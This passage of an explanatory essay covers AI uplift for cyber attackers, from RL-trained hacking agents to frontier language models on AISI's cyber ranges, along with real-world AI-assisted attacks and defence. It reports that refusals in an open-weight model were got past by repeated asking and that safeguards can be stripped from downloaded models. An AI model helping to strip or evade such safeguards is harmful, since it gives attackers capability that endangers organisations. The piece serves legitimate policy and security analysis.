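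A tool that succeeds 90% of the time doesn't help an expert who would succeed just as often without it, but it greatly helps a beginner who would otherwise have a 5% chance. Most experiments with hacking agents measure only the agent's success rate, with no human attacker involved.

A tool can provide uplift by giving a beginner an expert's skill, making an attack faster, letting one person attack many targets, or enabling an attack that was previously out of reach. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC considered it highly likely that AI tools would give more groups the ability to break into networks, which is uplift in skill.

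### Agents trained from scratch

DeepExploit and the agents trained in simulators give attackers no new capability, because anyone with Metasploit has the same exploits and can try them one after another. The agents might save time and reduce the skill needed to choose an exploit, but only on networks similar to those they trained on. An attacker who could build a good simulation of the target and train an agent in it could probably attack the target without the agent.

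These agents do have two advantages for a criminal. They need little computing power, since DeepExploit ran on a laptop and some later policies have just a few thousand parameters. They also have no built-in refusals, and no company monitors their use. Commercial language models often refuse to help with attacks. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to get around its cybersecurity safeguards, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

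But some language models now have similar advantages. Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and remove its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared open and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times. A long run against a simulated company network cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5. But GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through the 32-step attack, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse.

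A weak model can still be useful to an attacker who has many possible targets:

$$\text{cost per break-in} = \frac{\text{cost per attempt}}{\text{probability of success}}$$

Suppose a model that costs $1.19 per attempt gets into one real network in fifty, and a model that costs $85 per attempt gets into half of them. With these invented success rates, each break-in costs about $60 with the weaker model and $170 with the stronger one. A criminal who doesn't care which company they hit might therefore choose the weaker model, while a spy who wants one particular company's research needs the stronger one.

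### What language models changed

A language-model agent is a large language model that plans and uses tools in a loop. The model writes a command, and a surrounding program runs it and adds the output to the text the model reads before writing the next command.

Schwartz's agents started with no information about what any exploit did. A language model has already learned from manuals, source code and descriptions of past flaws, so it can recognize a program it has never attacked. It can also read an error message and change its approach, whereas the agent that Janisch and colleagues tested could only try again. Because it isn't limited to a fixed list of actions, it can write a new tool when no existing one fits, and it may find flaws that nobody has published.

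AI agents have trouble keeping track of a long attack. Researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, reviewed 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026. According to Markovic's account of the review, *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (2026), agents handle separate stages well but often lose track of credentials, open sessions and routes between machines when they move between stages. They also mistake plausible output for proof that an action worked. On the PentestEval benchmark, only 31% of complete attacks succeeded.

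The reviewers conclude that an agent must keep accurate, verified knowledge of its target, similar to the running record in Simon and colleagues' simulator. An agent's design can make a large difference. A research system called Incalmo reached its targets in 37 of 40 test networks, while the best comparison system reached them in 3.

Many of the reviewed studies probably used models that are now outdated. The strongest models of late 2026 have repeatedly completed long attacks.

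### Zero Energy

AISI tests language-model agents on cyber ranges. Its earlier ranges contained a planted route for the agent to find. One of them, The Last Ones, is the 32-step attack on which GLM-5.2 stalled. It has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. A newer version then completed it more often than not, and also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, as AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

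Zero Energy is harder and has no planted route. It represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, and security specialists reviewed its design. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI announced that two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed.

| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
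| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The models had access to the network but no login details, and their only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows machines. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The models formed and tested hypotheses about the network and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

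The range was new, so unlike Schwartz's agents, the models could not have practised on the network they attacked. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which shows that it is reliable on this network. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would succeed in all twelve less than 5% of the time. But every run attacked the same network, so the result doesn't show how many other networks the model could break into.

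The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI turned off the models' cybersecurity safeguards. The range had automated protection but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. As Thesis9 explains in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), this effectively gave the models a foothold, so the result is better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one. One Windows feature that protects login details was off, the latest software updates were missing, and the network had no cloud services or real users.

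The models might also have done better with internet access, which they lacked, or with a larger budget or a human guide. AISI therefore calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling".

AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, but a person had to supply only the goal. With access to such a model without its safeguards, a beginner could probably do far more on a network like this one than they could alone. An expert might gain mostly speed and scale.

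### New flaws in real software

New capability is easier to see in tests on real products. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra and reported the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. One benchmark, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
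|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

Irregular assigned the difficulty levels in advance, and they are only a rough guide, since both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones.

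GPT-6 Astra also discovered several zero-days, which are previously unknown flaws. One was in a widely used open-source database, and the model wrote an exploit that could run commands on the database server. DeepExploit could not have done this. Another flaw was in a browser, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox that normally contains such attacks, so a real attacker would need a second flaw to escape it.

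The last two rows are also important. GPT-6 Astra became much better at multi-stage attacks but hardly any better at avoiding detection, so its gains could be much smaller on a network with an alert security team than on Zero Energy. It also solved none of the elite challenges, and Irregular concludes that its abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets.

OpenAI calls its threshold for such abilities Critical. A model meets this threshold if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. AISI considers the Zero Energy results consistent with OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold.

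### How much of this is due to RL?

Developers first train language models to predict text, then often use RL to improve them on particular tasks. Hacking suits this training because a program can check whether an attack worked. For example, a practice machine can contain a secret string, called a flag, and the model receives a reward of 1 for finding it and 0 otherwise.

One common method has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each reward with the average for the group:

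$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is an advantage, as in DeepExploit's training, but it is calculated from the group average instead of a critic's estimate. If two of eight attempts find the flag, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely.

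If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. This would usually happen on a difficult machine if the agent started by typing random commands, because it would almost never find a flag. A language model can already succeed sometimes, and RL can make those successes more common, but some of the resulting skill comes from the model's earlier training.

AISI tracks how quickly these abilities are growing by estimating how long tasks would take a human expert and finding the longest ones that models complete 80% of the time. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Developers train these models, largely with RL, to work through a problem at length before answering. AISI had previously estimated a doubling every 8 months. The newer rate amounts to almost a sixfold increase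 in a year, compared with less than threefold at the older one. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

The timing suggests that RL contributed to the trend, but larger models and better training data could also explain some of it. Longer runs or better tools are unlikely explanations, because AISI limited every model to the same number of tokens (word fragments) per task and used simple surrounding software. AISI also chose late 2024 as the starting point, so the calculation doesn't independently show that progress sped up then.

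Much of the models' progress in hacking probably came from broader improvements, and RL on hacking tasks is probably not the main cause. AISI cites figures from METR, a research non-profit, that imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general. This suggests that models improved at ordinary programming about as quickly as at hacking.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers use agent frameworks that developers built for authorised security testing, and run them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Artex, the framework attracting the most attention, was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that criminals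 and state-sponsored groups use it.

None of the weaknesses in these attacks were new, and the NCSC says the frameworks give a typical attacker no new capability. It still calls them an uplift because they work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. They are noisy and therefore easy to detect, although future versions may be stealthier.

It is harder to tell how many attacks happened only because of AI. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that in September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but officials had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026) reports that in early November, officials still saw no rise in exploitation to match the number of newly discovered flaws. This doesn't necessarily contradict the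 NCSC's later warning. Some attackers may have used AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway, which would increase the number of AI-assisted attacks more than the total.

### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same agents to find weaknesses before attackers do. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists three broader uses: making systems harder to attack, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. Developers are already finding and fixing flaws on a large scale. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month.

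However, the NCSC's Dave Chismon argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. One reason may be that a failed exploit usually does an attacker little harm, while an automated defence that wrongly shuts down a server can stop a company from working. Finding a flaw also doesn't protect a machine until its owner installs the fix. Futurescot reports that the NCSC is nevertheless planning a national system of AI-powered defences called Cyber Shield.

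The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on the day AISI published the Zero Energy results. It cautioned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). But the NCSC thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet basic security standards. It advised organisations to remove unnecessary systems from the internet, patch the rest within hours and monitor them continuously.

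The NCSC expects open models to reach a similar level during 2027. AISI found that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, which would put the date between March and June 2027, counting from GPT-6.2 Astra's release in November 2026. AISI cautions that this gap does not predict whether open models will match the largest recent jumps. If they do, attackers will be able to run models of this strength without a company's safeguards or monitoring.
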